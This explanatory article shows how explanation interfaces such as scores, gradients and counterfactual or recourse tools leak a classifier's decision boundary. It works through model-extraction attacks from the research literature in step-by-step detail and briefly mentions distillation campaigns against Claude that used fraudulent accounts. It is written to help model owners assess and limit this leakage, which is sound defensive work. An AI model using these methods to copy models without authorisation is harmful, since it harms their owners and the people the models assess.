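# How interactive explanation tools reveal a model's decision boundary, and how to limit it

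## What a probing interface shows and what a copy of the model is worth

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into outcomes, such as loan applications into approved and refused, or emails into spam and not spam. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the outcome changes. This boundary is a line or curve when there are two input features, and a surface with too many dimensions to draw when there are fifty. Because training a good classifier takes data, expert labour and computing time, many owners keep the model secret and let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs.

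Some services now let a refused applicant change a figure in a form and see the new decision, or ask what would have reversed the old one. Each answer reveals something about where the decision boundary runs, and a person who collects enough answers can build a working copy of the model. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The deployed model is the target and the copy is the surrogate, though the vocabulary varies. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers, lists "victim", "oracle" and "mentor" among the names for the target, and "knockoff", "student" and "clone" among those for the surrogate.

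Suppose a lender approves applicants when 2 × income − debt is at least 6, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the line 2 × income − debt = 6, which passes through income 3 with no debt, income 5 with a debt of 4, and income 7 with a debt of 8. The applicant knows only her income, her debt, and that she was refused.

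Now suppose the lender's website has an income slider. She leaves the debt at 4, and the page shows "approved" at an income of 7 and "refused" at an income of 4. The boundary must lie between those two incomes, and she can close in on 5 by trying values in between. That gives her one point on the line. To find the line's slope, she has to repeat the search at a different debt.

### What the different answers show

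The slider returned only decisions. Other interfaces return more, and the same applicant would learn quite different things from them.

| Kind of answer | What she receives | What it shows about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Refused | Her point lies on the refused side |
| Score | 2 | One equation in the unknown weights |
| Feature attribution | Income +6, debt −4, measured from zero | Weights of 2 and −1, once she divides by her own figures |
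| Counterfactual explanation | "With an income of 5 you would have been approved" | A point on the boundary |
| Recourse, with income locked | "Reduce your debt to 0" | A point on the boundary, in a direction she can actually move |

Commercial machine-learning services commonly return scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values with the label. Feature attributions usually come from one of two methods, LIME or SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around one input and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features. The attribution in the table reveals the exact weights because the lender's rule is linear. If the boundary is curved, an attribution describes the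 model's behaviour only near one input.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) popularized the counterfactual explanation. In its example, a person is told that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though "small" depends on how one measures it. The applicant above could raise income alone to 5, cut debt alone to 0, or combine an income of 4.6 with a debt of 3.2, and all three points lie on the boundary line. The paper recommends counterfactuals partly because a model's owner can supply them without disclosing its internal logic, which could expose trade secrets, compromise other people's privacy or help applicants game the system. A minimal counterfactual does keep that logic hidden, but it reveals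 a point on the boundary itself, which label queries can only approach by trial.

But not every counterfactual is minimal. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) includes some that a standard generator produced for census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One of them turns a 33-year-old with an associate degree and no capital gains into a person with a doctorate and capital gains of 33,703. A point like that may lie far beyond the boundary. It still proves that the boundary passes somewhere between the two profiles, but it locates the boundary much less precisely than a minimal counterfactual would.

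Recourse adds the condition that the person must be able to make the change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines it as the ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable inputs, such as income, rather than age or marital status. The paper's tool lists options for someone denied credit, such as going from five credit cards to three or cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, and can also prove that no permitted change would help. If an applicant with an income of 2 has the lender's tool hold her income fixed and it finds no recourse, she learns that the lender refuses everyone at that income, whatever they owe.

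### Where people put the questions

With a prediction API, the simplest interface, a program sends inputs and gets labels or scores back. A what-if form or slider lets a person do the same on a screen. The best-known example is the What-If Tool (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), built for practitioners who want to probe their own models. Recourse tools let the user set limits first. In GAM Coach (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023), a rejected loan applicant marks which features are hard to change and what range is acceptable, and the tool searches for a plan within those limits.

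In an explanatory dialogue, the user types questions in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can return predictions, probabilities, feature importances, counterfactuals and the effect of a hypothetical change in a single chat. A language model translates each question into a command in a small programming language, and the system runs that command on the classifier, so the answers are computed facts about the classifier. By contrast, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examines counterfactuals that language models generate to explain their own decisions. It reports that leading models, when prompted for counterfactuals, nearly always name a change that does reverse their decision. But such a change can still be much larger than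 necessary, in which case it is a poor guide to where the boundary lies.

Some dialogue tools have a narrower scope. The chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) answers questions about an explanation of an applicant's score and points out when a question goes beyond what that explanation can support. Participants in the study had to ask it at least six questions before they could go on. Designers expect honest people to question these tools repeatedly, so a long series of queries is not in itself a sign of theft.

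What an interface returns matters more than its type. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object to calling every service that hides its parameters "black-box". The term covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each feature), although the second can be nearly as revealing as an open model. They propose recording separately what the attacker already knows about the model and what the interface discloses, and those two lists are a good starting point for judging a release.

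### Who wants a copy

A competitor may copy a model to save money. Tramèr and his co-authors noted that Google let model owners charge at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, and a customer who extracts the model can stop paying. The largest campaigns on public record concern language models, where training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) attributes shorter development times and lower training costs to such campaigns. Both documents also call distillation a legitimate technique in itself. They are good evidence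 that the commercial motive is real and that some firms will open thousands of accounts, but they don't show how many answers it takes to copy a loan model, which is far smaller than a language model.

An applicant may want to be approved without becoming a better risk. Wang and his co-authors concede that one could call GAM Coach "too transparent" for this reason, and give the example of someone who opens more credit cards because the model happens to reward it. They suggest that a bank worried about this could bar the tool from recommending changes to such features. But the model can't distinguish gaming from recourse, because the difference is whether a change also makes the person more likely to repay, and the model may be wrong about that. An applicant who wants to game the model also doesn't need a copy of the whole model if she knows the boundary near her own figures.

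Other attackers want the copy as a tool for further attacks. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this motive reconnaissance, as distinct from theft. Someone with a good copy of a fraud detector can search for fraudulent transactions it misses, with no rate limit and nobody watching, and then try them on the real detector. A copy can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is known as membership inference.

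Some people would copy a model for reasons most of us would support. An auditor or a journalist might copy a lender's model to check, without the lender's cooperation, whether it treats similar applicants from different groups differently. Oksuz and his co-authors count auditing among the legitimate purposes of explanations. But an auditor's queries may look just like a competitor's, so a limit that stops one will tend to stop the other.

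### How good the copy is

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which surrogate and target give the same decision. For a reference set X of inputs, a target t and a surrogate s,

fidelity(s) = (number of x in X with s(x) = t(x)) / (number of inputs in X).

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the copy's decisions with the truth. A faithful copy repeats the target's mistakes, which a thief who only wants a good model would prefer to avoid. The highest level of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy agrees with the target on every possible input. A functionally equivalent copy can contain different numbers. For example, a surrogate that approves when 4 × income − 2 × debt is at least 12 is functionally equivalent to the lender's rule because it draws the same line.

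With two features, anyone can see that the lines coincide. For neural networks, Jagielski and his co-authors show that checking whether two models match is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are available, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, people therefore report fidelity on a chosen set of inputs, and the result depends heavily on which inputs they choose.

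Suppose a competitor's surrogate ignores debt and approves anyone with an income of at least 4. The competitor tests it on 100 typical applicants. Ninety-five of them owe exactly 2, and at that level of debt the lender's rule also approves anyone with an income of at least 4, so the two models agree on all 95. The other five earn 5 and owe 8. The lender scores them 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 and refuses them, but the surrogate approves them, so its fidelity is 95%.

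Yet this surrogate leaves out half of the rule. It is wrong about every applicant who owes 8 and earns at least 4 but less than 7. Its decisions differ from the real model's on 17% of test inputs spread evenly over incomes and debts from 0 to 10. It would also mislead the applicant from the beginning, who earns 3 and owes 4. By the surrogate's rule, she would be approved if she raised her income to 4, but the real lender would then score her 4 and refuse her again.

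Tramèr and his co-authors guard against this by measuring error twice, once on data that resemble the training set and once on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. The two errors do not always diverge as they do here, but one has to compute both to find out. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which extracts random forests (models that combine many decision trees), finds the two errors "often very well aligned", for example on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders.

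Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that the answers an attacker collects never determine a single surrogate, and that many equally faithful surrogates may treat individuals differently. They extracted neural networks trained on US census data, then made 5,000 variants of each copy at every setting by randomly switching off a small share of its units. On the task of predicting income, with at most 3% of units off, between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting decision from at least one variant. This range overstates the problem, because a person counts even if only one of the 5,000 variants conflicts. The reference model and its most deviant variant disagreed on 8% to 10% of people on the income task, and on close to zero on a task about who had moved house. The variants are also perturbations of one stolen copy per attack,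 so they only approximate what 5,000 separate thefts would produce.

Even so, the finding affects how useful a copy is to different people. A competitor who wants a model that lends about as well as the original can tolerate disagreement over individuals. An applicant who wants to game the rule cares about a small stretch of the boundary, which an average over typical applicants barely measures. An auditor is in the worst position, because Baltz and his co-authors found that measures of fairness between groups also vary among near-equivalent copies. Discrimination that appears in a copy may therefore be absent from the original, or the other way round.

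Whoever releases an interface like the lender's can start by counting the answers needed to copy a simple model, then compare the published attacks with what the interface returns. The next step is to attempt an extraction before anyone else does. The last is to limit what the interface reveals about the model, combining the limits so that a refused applicant still gets an answer she can use.

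## Counting the answers needed to copy a simple model

The lender's rule is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. With p features, it has p weights and one cut-off, or p + 1 numbers. The boundary depends only on their ratios, so p numbers determine it. The lender uses two features, so its boundary is a line, and two points on that line determine it.

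How many answers it takes to learn those numbers depends on what each answer contains. For a classifier with 20 features, someone might need 220 approve-or-refuse answers but only one counterfactual.

### Labels

Suppose the lender's income slider runs from $0 to $200,000 in steps of $100, and the page shows only "approved" or "refused". The applicant leaves her debt at $40,000. If the lender refuses an income of zero and approves one of $200,000, the decision changes at one of 2,000 steps. She tries $100,000 and the lender approves, so the change is in the lower 1,000 steps. An approval at $50,000 leaves 500, and a refusal at $25,000 leaves 250. This method, called binary search, halves the number of remaining steps with each answer. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, eleven answers are enough to find the step where the decision changes, which is at $50,000.

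She then sets her debt to $20,000, searches again, and arrives at an income of $40,000 after eleven more answers. In tens of thousands of dollars, with income first, she now has the points (5, 4) and (4, 2). The only line through both is 2 × income − debt = 6, so she has the lender's whole rule after 22 answers.

Because the slider moves in $100 steps, she knows each point only to within $100, and the error grows when she extends the line beyond the debts she searched. At a debt of $100,000, her estimate of the required income could be wrong by up to $400. Searching at debts of $0 and $100,000 would have kept the error within $100 everywhere in between. A slider with $1 steps would give more precise points, and although it has a hundred times as many positions, each search would take only 18 answers instead of 11.

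With p features she needs p such searches, each with the other features at a different setting. That makes 11p answers, or 220 for 20 features.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies how a spammer could use label queries to get a message past a filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. She changes the first to match the second, one feature at a time, until the decision flips. The last feature she changed must carry some weight, and a binary search along it finds the boundary. She then moves one unit away from the boundary and searches along each of the other features to find how far she must go to return to it. A longer distance means a smaller weight. In the lender's case, she would lower income by 1, from (5, 4) to (4, 4), then lower debt until the lender approves, which happens at a debt of 2. Two units of debt make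 up for one unit of income, so debt has half the weight. Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision she wants.

When Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models with 40 features on average, it needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. That is roughly 50 for each unknown number, presumably because they searched much more finely than a slider with $100 steps allows. They also tried adaptive retraining, a less exact method in which the attacker trains a surrogate on a first batch of answers, queries the inputs where the surrogate's predictions are least certain, and trains it again. This took 827 queries on average, less than half as many as the first attack, and produced surrogates that agreed with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs.

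An attacker may have only decisions on cases she did not choose, such as her friends' applications. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, work out which other decisions can be inferred from such a collection when the model is linear. A straight path can cross a linear boundary only once. So if the lender refuses (3, 4) and approves (5, 2), it must also refuse (1, 6), which lies further along the same path on the refused side. With many answers, an ordinary optimization program can determine which other decisions the attacker can infer without asking.

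### Exact scores

An exact probability contains much more than a label. Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, a common linear classifier that turns its weighted total into a probability. It computes

z = a × income + b × debt + c,

reports the probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and approves when P is at least one half, which is the same as z being at least 0. For this lender a is 2, b is −1 and c is −6. The applicant knows the formula but not the three numbers. She can undo the last step, though, because z = ln(P/(1 − P)), and each probability she receives then becomes an ordinary linear equation in a, b and c.

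| Income | Debt | Probability shown | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.799% | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 11.920% | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.743% | −3 |

Raising income by 1 raised z by 2, so a is 2. Lowering debt by 1 raised z by 1, so b is −1. Putting both into the first row gives 6 − 4 + c = −4, so c is −6. Three answers were enough for three unknowns, and in general p + 1 answers are enough for p features, provided that no equation follows from the others. Three queries that all left debt at 4 would not have been enough, because the effect of debt could not be separated from c.

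If the lender showed a credit score instead, the applicant could recover its formula in the same way. She would also have to find the cut-off, either from the lender's published terms or with one more binary search.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack on logistic regressions they trained on a range of public datasets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as the target on every input they tested. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so training on millions of records gives no extra protection.

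They then attacked the 2016 versions of two commercial services, targeting models in their own accounts. On Amazon, copying a model that recognizes handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The model had 64 features and ten possible outcomes, so there were 10 × 65 = 650 numbers to find. Copying a model trained on census data to predict income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. By default, Amazon sorted numerical features into bins and gave each bin its own weight, so the attackers first had to find the edges of the bins, using line searches much like the applicant's. Both copies matched their targets on all tested inputs.

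BigML let owners charge for decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether the debt is above 2, and end at a leaf with a decision and a confidence value. Equation solving doesn't work on a tree, but the confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use it to recognize which leaf an input has reached. The attacker then varies one feature at a time to find where the leaf changes. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries, and copying a larger tree, trained on a survey about steak, took 4,013. The smaller tree would have taken 1,722 queries if BigML had only answered requests with every feature filled in.

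All of this depends on exact probabilities. Rounded ones give only approximate equations, and Tramèr and colleagues separately tested how much rounding weakens the attack.

### Gradients

Some explanation methods, especially for images, return a gradient or a picture made from one. If a model's output is just the weighted total, the gradient at every input is the list of weights, so one query reveals the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from this case.

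Copying a logistic model requires one more number, the probability P, because the model's gradient is the list of weights multiplied by P(1 − P). At an income of 3 and a debt of 4, the lender's gradient is (0.0353, −0.0177). The applicant knows P is 0.01799, so she divides the gradient by P(1 − P), which is 0.0177, and gets the weights 2 and −1. She can then calculate the constant from the same probability. If she had only the gradient, she would still know that income counts twice as much as debt, and she could locate the decision boundary with one binary search using eleven labels.

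The paper's main theorem concerns a small neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a rule known as ReLU). The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. As long as the same units are active, meaning their outputs are positive, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. When an input crosses the border where one unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's contribution.

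The attacker therefore picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find the h places where the gradient jumps. The difference across each jump gives her one unit's weights, except for their sign. She then requests 2h ordinary outputs and solves a system of equations for the signs. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to h log h, regardless of d. With predictions alone, it must grow at least in proportion to d × h. A network with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units has 2,020 parameters, and each prediction gives one number to help determine them, while each gradient gives 100. The proof requires exact gradients and hidden units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

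For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained surrogates to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, their copy of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, copying the same design took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two much deeper networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. All these figures are based on the copy's accuracy rather than its fidelity.

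The gap widened when the attacker had no realistic images and sent random noise. Ten gradient queries then produced a copy of the MNIST network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced one that was 71% accurate. Smoothing the gradients, as some tools do to make the pictures more readable, made practically no difference.

A loan website is unlikely to show gradients, but an applicant can estimate them using a slider that shows exact scores. The applicant moves each feature slightly, notes how much the score changes, and can estimate the gradient from p + 1 scores. Milli and colleagues use the same substitution to turn their network attack into one that needs only predictions, though it takes about d times as many queries.

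### Counterfactuals

Otto and colleagues show that how much a single answer from a counterfactual tool reveals about a model depends largely on how the smallest change is defined. They assume a linear model and a tool that always returns the nearest point with the other decision.

The first case uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The applicant with income 3 and debt 4 receives the answer (4.6, 3.2), a change of +1.6 in income and −0.8 in debt. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the change is proportional to the model's weights. Income must therefore count twice as much as debt, with the opposite sign. The rule compares 2 × income − debt with a cut-off, which must be 9.2 − 3.2 = 6 because (4.6, 3.2) lies on the boundary. The applicant now knows the whole line from one answer, and she knows which side the lender refuses because it refused her.

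The same holds with 20 features or 2,000. One counterfactual is enough whenever the distance is differentiable, which roughly means that the set of points at any fixed distance from her has no corners. Someone who doesn't know which side of the boundary is which also needs one label.

If the tool instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, raising income to 5 takes 2 units of change and cutting debt to 0 takes 4. The mixed answer (4.6, 3.2) takes 2.4, so the tool returns (5, 4). With this distance, changing only the feature with the largest weight always reaches the boundary with the smallest total change, because a unit of change in that feature moves the model's score the most.

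The answer (5, 4) gives her one point on the boundary and shows that debt weighs no more than income. Many rules fit both facts. A lender that ignored debt and required an income of 5 would have given the same answer, and one that required income to exceed debt by 1 might have too.

She can ask again from a different starting point, but only some starting points give her a new answer. From an income of 2 and a debt of 4, the tool would send her to (5, 4) again. From an income of 3 and a debt of 2, it would send her to (4, 2), the second point she needs to determine the line. Otto and colleagues give a procedure that avoids wasted queries for a model with p features. The first query shows which direction the tool moves people, and the next p start from points chosen so that their answers are guaranteed to be independent. That makes p + 1 queries, or 21 for 20 features. The lender's line needed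 only two because the second starting point was well chosen. If the attacker's first few starting points happen to lie on the boundary, the total can rise to 2p − 1.

Some lenders might add a safety margin to their advice, so that an applicant who falls slightly short of it still gets approved. Researchers call this a robust counterfactual. With Euclidean distance and a margin of about $4,500, the applicant's answer becomes (5, 3). Her change is now +2 and −1, which is again proportional to the weights. If she knows the size of the margin, she can move back by that distance to find the line.

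Otto and colleagues calculate that copying the model takes one robust counterfactual and one label when the distance is differentiable. For the sum of absolute changes, it takes p + 1 of each, twice as many queries as without the margin, which they describe as an added layer of privacy. This seems to add little privacy in a recourse tool, since anyone who asks how to reverse a refusal already has the label. Keeping the margin secret would protect the model a little more. With Euclidean distance, the applicant would still learn the slope from one answer, but she would need eleven labels to find the line's position.

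| Kind of answer | Queries for p features | With 20 features | What the attacker must also have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, searched over 2,000 steps | 11p | 220 | A range that crosses the boundary |
| Exact probability | p + 1 | 21 | A logistic model and independent inputs |
| Gradient with its probability | 1 | 1 | A logistic model |
| Counterfactual, Euclidean distance | 1 | 1 | The distance rule and one label |
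| Counterfactual, sum of absolute changes | p + 1 | 21 | The distance rule and one label |
| Robust counterfactual, Euclidean distance | 1, plus 1 label | 2 | The distance rule and the margin |
| Robust counterfactual, sum of absolute changes | p + 1, plus p + 1 labels | 42 | The distance rule and the margin |

### Which assumptions fail in practice

The single-query result is the most alarming in the table, but it depends on the attacker knowing the distance rule. Real tools often rescale features so that a dollar of debt and a year of employment become comparable. Suppose the lender's tool gives a change in debt half the weight of the same change in income. It would then send the applicant to (4, 2), a change of +1 and −2. If she took this for an ordinary Euclidean answer, she would conclude that debt counts twice as much as income, and that the lender approves anyone whose income is at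 least double their debt. That rule is badly wrong, but (4, 2) is still on the true boundary, so a second answer from a different start would give her the line even if she didn't know the distance rule.

Learning theorists have studied how the rule for picking the example affects the number of answers needed. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) observes that if the rule is unrestricted, the examples could serve as a code that identifies the model. Requiring the rule to pick the closest example with a different label removes the freedom to choose examples this way.

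The tool must also return the exact minimum, and Otto and colleagues acknowledge that practical tools often use heuristic searches that stop at a good answer. If the tool sent the applicant to (5, 3.5), slightly past the boundary, she would infer weights in the ratio 4 to −1 and estimate that someone without debt needs an income of about $41,000, when the true figure is $30,000. But the inexact answer still gives her an approved point, and she can run a binary search between it and her own position. With inexact counterfactuals, the number of queries she needs moves back towards the number needed with labels alone, which is still low for a linear model. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (2026) formally analyses this situation for a tool whose error depends on how far the input lies from the boundary.

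The least realistic assumption is that inputs can take any real value. A form may accept only certain ranges, and features such as home ownership have only two values, so an attacker can't search between them. Lowd and Meek show that exact recovery can then become much harder. For example, suppose a spam filter blocks any message whose words have a total weight above 11, where three words weigh 3, 4 and 8 and a fourth weighs 0.5. The fourth word matters only in a message that contains the words weighing 3 and 8 but not the one weighing 4. To learn that it matters, the attacker must find that combination, and every additional word doubles the number of combinations. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a feature ever matters is NP-complete, and so NP-hard, like checking whether two neural networks match.

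That result gives the lender less protection than it gives the exact weights. With yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek could still use a reasonable number of queries to find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that adaptive retraining copied linear models about as accurately when the service itself converted categories into yes-or-no features.

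Locking a feature can also hide the slope. With income locked, the tool sends the applicant to (3, 0) whichever distance it uses, so even a Euclidean answer does not reveal the slope. Otto and colleagues exclude constrained counterfactuals like this from their theorems.

Assuming a linear model is more realistic in lending than in most fields. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules on explainability and documentation favour such models. Even so, a model can be linear in the features it computes without being linear in the values the applicant enters. With Amazon's bins, for example, the weighted total moves in jumps as income rises. If the boundary bends or jumps, a counterfactual describes only the part of it near one point, and the number of features no longer determines how many answers are needed to copy the model. Researchers have still used counterfactuals to copy trees and neural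 networks, but their counts of the answers needed come mostly from experiments.

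## What extraction experiments with counterfactuals have found

The simplest way to use counterfactuals against a nonlinear model is as extra training data. Each query gives the attacker two labelled points, her own input with its decision and the counterfactual with the opposite decision. After 1,000 queries she has 2,000 points, half on each side of the boundary, and she trains a surrogate on all of them.

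### Copying a small neural network

Aïvodji and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2020, on three public datasets. Adult contains census data on income for 48,842 people, with 11 features. COMPAS covers 7,214 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The third dataset describes 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users, some of whom defaulted. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on two thirds of the records, let the attacker draw queries from a sixth, and measured fidelity on the remaining sixth. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, a program that can return several counterfactuals for one input but does not guarantee that any is the closest.

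With 1,000 queries, the surrogates agreed with the target on 94% to 95% of people in Adult, 92% to 94% in COMPAS and about 98% in the credit card data. With 100 queries, agreement was 89% on Adult and 97% on the credit card data.

A repeat of the Adult experiment used attackers who knew less, because a competitor seldom has a random sample of a lender's applicants. One attacker knew only the marginals, which are the frequencies of each feature's values taken separately. She might know how many people are women and how many have a doctorate, but not how many women have a doctorate. She invented people by drawing each feature independently from its marginal. Another attacker knew only which values were possible and drew them uniformly, which can produce people who could not exist.

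| What the attacker knew about the people in Adult | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 500 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had real records from the same population | 89.0–89.4% | 92.2–93.6% | 94.2–94.9% |
| Marginals only | 86.2–86.5% | 91.7–92.1% | 92.6–93.5% |
| Possible values only | 81.6–82.3% | 83.7–85.8% | 83.7–85.8% |

Each range covers four versions of the attack, and the result for each version is an average over ten runs. The versions differ in whether the attacker knew the target's architecture and whether DiCE used the training data, and neither made much difference. An attacker who didn't know the architecture tried five others and kept the best copy. A lender therefore gains little by keeping its network's architecture secret.

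For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a surrogate on labels alone, using all 8,059 records in the attacker's share of Adult. Its fidelity was 81.3%, lower than with 100 counterfactual queries, but this surrogate had probably learned little more than to predict the most common answer. It predicted people's actual income correctly 76.06% of the time, and always predicting $50,000 or less would do as well, because about 76% of the people in Adult earn that little. The label-only surrogate for the credit card data probably had the same problem. It was right 77.86% of the time, and about 78% of the cardholders did not default.

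If so, the experiment exaggerates how much counterfactuals add to labels. Counterfactuals give the attacker equal numbers of approvals and refusals, which helps when one decision is rare, but she could also balance the labels by giving the rare decision more weight in training. The weak baseline also helps interpret the table. On Adult, saying "no" to everyone seems to give a fidelity of about 81%. The attacker who knew only the possible values did slightly better than that, while the one who knew the marginals built a useful copy.

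Many tools offer several counterfactuals, so that someone who can't raise her income can see what paying off debt would do. Aïvodji and colleagues tested three, five and seven counterfactuals per query, and fidelity rose with the number. It also tended to rise when they set DiCE to weight closeness and variety more heavily. A query that returns five counterfactuals yields six labelled points, including the original input, so a service that counts only requests will underestimate how much information it has released.

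### Why the copy puts its boundary in the wrong place

Suppose the lender's applicants all owe $40,000, so the boundary is at an income of $50,000. An attacker asks about an income of $10,000, and the tool returns a counterfactual of $50,000. Her training data now contain a refusal at $10,000, an approval at $50,000 and nothing in between. Most training methods will put the boundary near the middle, at about $30,000, because that separates the two points by the widest margin. Her surrogate then approves people with incomes between $30,000 and $50,000, all of whom the lender refuses.

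Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) call this "decision boundary shift" in *DualCF*. It arises because the training program treats the counterfactual as an ordinary approved applicant, even though the attacker knows that it lies at or near the boundary. More queries reduce the error mainly when some fall close to the boundary. For example, a query at an income of 4 would move the surrogate's boundary to about 4.5. With few queries, the result depends on where the attacker started, so two attackers who make the same number of queries can end up with quite different copies.

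Wang and his co-authors raised the probability of approval that a counterfactual must reach from 60% to 90% in steps, and this made little difference to the shift in the copies. Counterfactuals with a higher probability should lie further from the boundary, which might be expected to remove the shift. But training pushes a neural network towards high confidence on all its training examples, so the probability can climb from 60% to 90% over a very short distance. For the same reason, a lender that requires a high probability may be adding a much smaller safety margin to its advice than it thinks.

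### Correcting the shift

In the method from the DualCF paper, the attacker then submits the counterfactual as a new application and asks what would reverse that decision. The tool returns a point on the original side of the boundary. This gives her two points with opposite decisions at similar distances from the boundary, so a surrogate whose boundary lies halfway between them is about right. DualCF leaves the original input out of the surrogate's training data, although a variant that included it did slightly better.

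For a linear model, the pair is enough to recover the boundary exactly. The lender that adds a margin to its advice sends the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 to (5, 3). She submits (5, 3) and asks what would get it refused. If the tool uses the same margin in the other direction, it returns (4.2, 3.4). The midpoint of the two answers, (4.6, 3.2), lies on the boundary because the two margins cancel. Going from the second answer to the first adds 0.8 to income and takes 0.4 off debt, so income counts twice as much as debt, with the opposite sign. She can work out the whole rule from these two answers, even if the lender keeps the margin secret. Wang and colleagues prove this for linear models and leave the extension to other models open.

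The DualCF experiments attacked small neural networks trained on five datasets. Two were artificial, one with a straight boundary and one with an S-shaped boundary. Two were credit datasets covering about 20,000 and 10,500 people, and the fifth contained 506 records of Boston house prices. Each attack was run 100 times at each number of queries. With few queries, DualCF had higher fidelity on average than the method of Aïvodji and colleagues, which in turn beat using labels alone, and DualCF's results generally varied less from run to run. These differences shrank as the number of queries grew. However, DualCF makes two counterfactual requests for each starting point, so its advantage is smaller for an attacker who pays by the request.

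DualCF also needs a tool that shows approved applicants what would get them refused. Wang and his co-authors concede that this is an uncommon request, but argue that it can help warn people what to avoid. One possible countermeasure they list is to give advice only on how to turn a refusal into an approval.

One-way advice would not stop the Counterfactual Clamping Attack, which Dissanayake and Dutta describe in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), because the attack changes how the surrogate is trained rather than which questions the attacker asks. It uses a loss function, the formula that scores a surrogate's errors during training, that treats counterfactuals differently from ordinary inputs. An ordinary loss keeps falling as the surrogate becomes more certain about each approved point, so training pushes the boundary away from the counterfactual. The attack's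 loss only requires the counterfactual to be on the approved side, so the boundary can stay next to it. Dissanayake and Dutta report that their method reduces boundary shift and improves fidelity on several datasets. An attacker can apply it to answers already collected, without sending another query.

Their theory also explains how closest counterfactuals can outline a curved boundary. Suppose a model approves everyone inside a circle. The shortest path from a refused applicant to the circle meets it at a right angle, so each answer gives the attacker a point on the circle and the direction of the tangent there. The circle lies on one side of every tangent, so four evenly spaced tangents enclose it in a square with 27% more area than the circle. Eight form an octagon with 5.5% more, and sixteen reduce the excess to 1.3%.

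With two features, doubling the number of tangents divides the excess by about four. For a smooth convex region with d features, dividing the excess volume by four takes roughly 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many tangents, which is over 500,000 times as many for 20 features. The argument also requires the region to be convex, with no dents. A surrogate trained on the same answers can do much better if the target is simpler than the worst smooth shape, but its fidelity then has to be measured because the theory no longer guarantees much.

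### Rebuilding a tree piece by piece

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of straight pieces parallel to the axes. A random forest has the same kind of boundary, usually with more pieces. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* presents the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which exploits this structure without training a surrogate.

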